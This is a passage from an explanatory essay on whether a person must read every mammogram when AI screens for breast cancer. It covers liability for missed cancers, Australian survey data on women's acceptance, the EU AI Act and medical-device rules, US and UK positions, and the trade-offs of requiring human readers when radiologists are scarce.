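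It makes sense to keep human readers for groups in which the software hasn't been adequately tested, however much work it saves on average. This would add little work if the group is small. If 5% of women kept ordinary double reading, the 64% reduction in readings seen in Córdoba would fall to about 60%. But readers may also do worse for some groups, so a programme should measure how well both readers and software perform in each group before it assumes that a person is safer. It would also have to record ethnicity, which some women may not want to disclose.

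### Who answers for a missed cancer?

The law varies between countries, but a woman whose cancer was missed can usually make a claim against the clinician, the hospital and the software's manufacturer. The clinician may be liable if the reading fell below the standard of a competent colleague and the delay caused harm. The hospital usually pays for its employees' negligence, and may also be at fault for choosing unsuitable software, setting a bad threshold or ignoring warnings. The manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective, and the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software as a product.

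A miss doesn't prove fault, because many interval cancers don't show on the earlier mammogram. If no person read the image, no reader can be accused of carelessness either. The hospital can reply that it used certified software as intended, and the manufacturer that it never promised to find every cancer. A woman could therefore have a tumour that is clearly visible on her old mammogram, with nobody legally responsible for missing it.

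Requiring a radiologist to sign off every image would give patients someone to sue, but it might not improve their care. At the rate seen in Córdoba, a radiologist who checked 5,000 images a year that the AI had cleared, at about 25 seconds each, would see two or three cancers and could take the blame for missing any of them. People sometimes call this position a "moral crumple zone", because the radiologist absorbs the blame for the failures of a system she has little power to correct.

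Radiologists in both PRAIM and the Stockholm trial dismissed many of the AI's flags, so people clearly can overrule false alarms. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in arguing that there is no evidence that human oversight works. But people are much worse at finding what the software has missed, which is the error that a signature on a cleared image is supposed to prevent.

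The need for someone to answer for mistakes is a weak reason to have a person read every image. A programme could name a director with the power to change the software's threshold or stop using it, and agree in advance with the manufacturer who will compensate women for missed cancers. These steps would help an injured woman more than blaming a radiologist who had 25 seconds to look at her images.

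### Would women accept it?

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 to choose between pairs of imaginary screening programmes. All the programmes used AI, but they differed in its role, accuracy, ownership, training data and use of personal data, and in how long women waited for results. The researchers used the answers to calculate how much faster results would have to arrive for people to accept a smaller human role than having two specialists who could both see the AI's results.

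| Arrangement | Results would have to arrive sooner by |
|---|---|
| One specialist and AI | 10 days |
| AI clears very-low-risk images, specialists read the rest | 21 days |
| AI alone | 39 days |

Australian women currently wait about 14 days, so no increase in speed could make up for the last two arrangements. Higher accuracy would not be enough either. The AI described in the survey ranged from more accurate than 75% of radiologists to more accurate than all of them. In the fitted model, going from the lowest accuracy to the highest more than makes up for losing one specialist, but it falls slightly short of making up for unread images and makes up for less than half of the objection to AI alone.

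These averages combine very different opinions. About 40% of participants cared most about accuracy and showed no clear preference between AI alone and two specialists. Another 42% strongly disliked letting AI clear images or work alone. The remaining 18% objected most to foreign commercial ownership, but according to the model, they also preferred less accurate AI, so its figures for this group are hard to trust.

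Pearce and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which more than three quarters of respondents wanted a human check, and an Italian one in which 94% said a radiologist should always report on the mammogram. Swedish women seem more willing to do without a human check. According to *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, a Swedish study found strong support even for fully autonomous decisions, though women most trusted doctors and AI working together.

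Lower attendance could undo the benefits of AI. Pearce and colleagues predicted that replacing one of the two specialists with AI would reduce attendance by 5.3% among women who had been screened before. Under the NHS model's assumptions, a fall of five percentage points would lead to roughly 20 to 40 more breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women invited. In the same model, replacing one specialist with AI prevents 39 deaths per 100,000, so half or more of the gain could be lost.

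The real effect is probably smaller. Only 21% of participants fully understood that two radiologists already read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements, and saying no in an online survey is much easier than giving up screening. Pearce and colleagues also note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI. EDITH will provide better evidence because, as LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports, women can opt out. But staff make all the clinical decisions in EDITH, so its opt-out rate won't show how women would react to images that no person reads.

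A programme could offer human reading to women who ask for it instead of requiring it for everyone. Twelve percent of Australian participants said they would never attend under the AI options they chose. If the same share asked for human reading in Córdoba, the reduction in readings there would fall from 64% to 56%. If 42% asked, it would fall to 37%. The software could still check these women's images after two people had read them.

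### What do the rules require for one image?

| Rules | Must a person read each image? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not expressly, but people must be able to oversee the system and override it |
| EU medical-device law | It depends on the use that the software's certificate covers |
| US device authorisation | It depends on the device, and some retinal photographs need no clinician |
| UK National Screening Committee | Yes, because it does not recommend AI reading outside research |

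The AI Act's oversight rule, as it currently appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risks and the system's level of autonomy.

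Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medical images, which suggests that the legislators did not intend to require a radiologist to confirm every normal mammogram. Hovda and colleagues interpret the Act more strictly, and a court might agree, because it is hard to see how anyone could reverse a decision about an image they had no reason to open.

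The AI Act also leaves EU data-protection law in force (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). That law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Lawyers could argue over whether a letter reporting a normal mammogram counts as one.

None of the Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that these changes took effect on 27 July 2026. Software already on the market by August 2028 generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Software intended for use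 by public authorities, which may include software for many national screening programmes, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

The oversight duty for medical devices could change before it applies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) proposed changing the list of product laws that bring AI under the Act. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, this would have exempted medical devices from most of the Act, but the Parliament and the Council kept them fully within it. The final law still lets the Commission limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, if product law protects people at least as well. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that in December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee supported removing overlapping requirements and wanted hospitals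 to have rules on human supervision of high-risk devices.

EU medical-device law covers the use a manufacturer sells its software for. It does not require a person to read every image, since Vara's certificate allows its software to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (TechRepublic, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*, 2026). A hospital that let other software do this without a suitable certificate would exceed that software's approved use.

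In the United States, authorisation also depends on the stated use. The Food and Drug Administration allows IDx-DR to assess retinal photographs without a clinician interpreting them. For mammograms, however, federal quality standards require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images.

The UK National Screening Committee reviewed the use of AI for reading mammograms and found the evidence too limited in quality and quantity to recommend it. Its *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) restricts AI to research "until we know it works" and tells services to seek approval from their regional commissioners before changing how they deliver screening. Good results from the EDITH trial could therefore change the committee's position, but they would not satisfy someone who believes on principle that a person should see every image.

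### The harm that a human requirement can do

Requiring human review also harms patients if the reviewer makes the result worse. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, even when they could see its predictions. If a less accurate person has the final say, they will overturn some of the software's correct answers. When a radiologist dismisses a cancer that the software flagged, the patient is no better off than if the software had missed it.

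Requiring a human reader can also leave some people untested. If the law demanded one for every retinal photograph, clinics without a reader would have to send their patients elsewhere, and some of those patients would never go.

Breast screening has too few readers. The Royal College of Radiologists told LBC that patients face long waits for scan results, and that it expects over 20% of breast radiologists to retire by 2030. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) also describes staff shortages that delay care. When readers are short, the time they spend on images that are almost certainly normal leaves less for women who may have cancer.

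The Córdoba figures give an idea of how long those delays would have to be. One radiologist reading all 19,917 cleared images would need about 227 hours and find about six cancers. In the same time, a clinic could assess 227 recalled women, about 30 of whom would have cancer. If the six women would otherwise wait a year on average for their diagnosis, reading their images saves 312 weeks of delay in total. Assessing the recalled women first saves more only if it brings those 30 diagnoses forward by over ten weeks each.

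Most programmes should be able to avoid waits that long, so a shortage of radiologists doesn't automatically justify leaving images unread. But where a queue has lasted for months, clearing some images without a reader would also let the women further back be seen sooner, so a shorter delay would be enough to justify it. A programme in that position could do more harm by insisting on a reader for every low-risk image than by letting well-tested software clear some of them.
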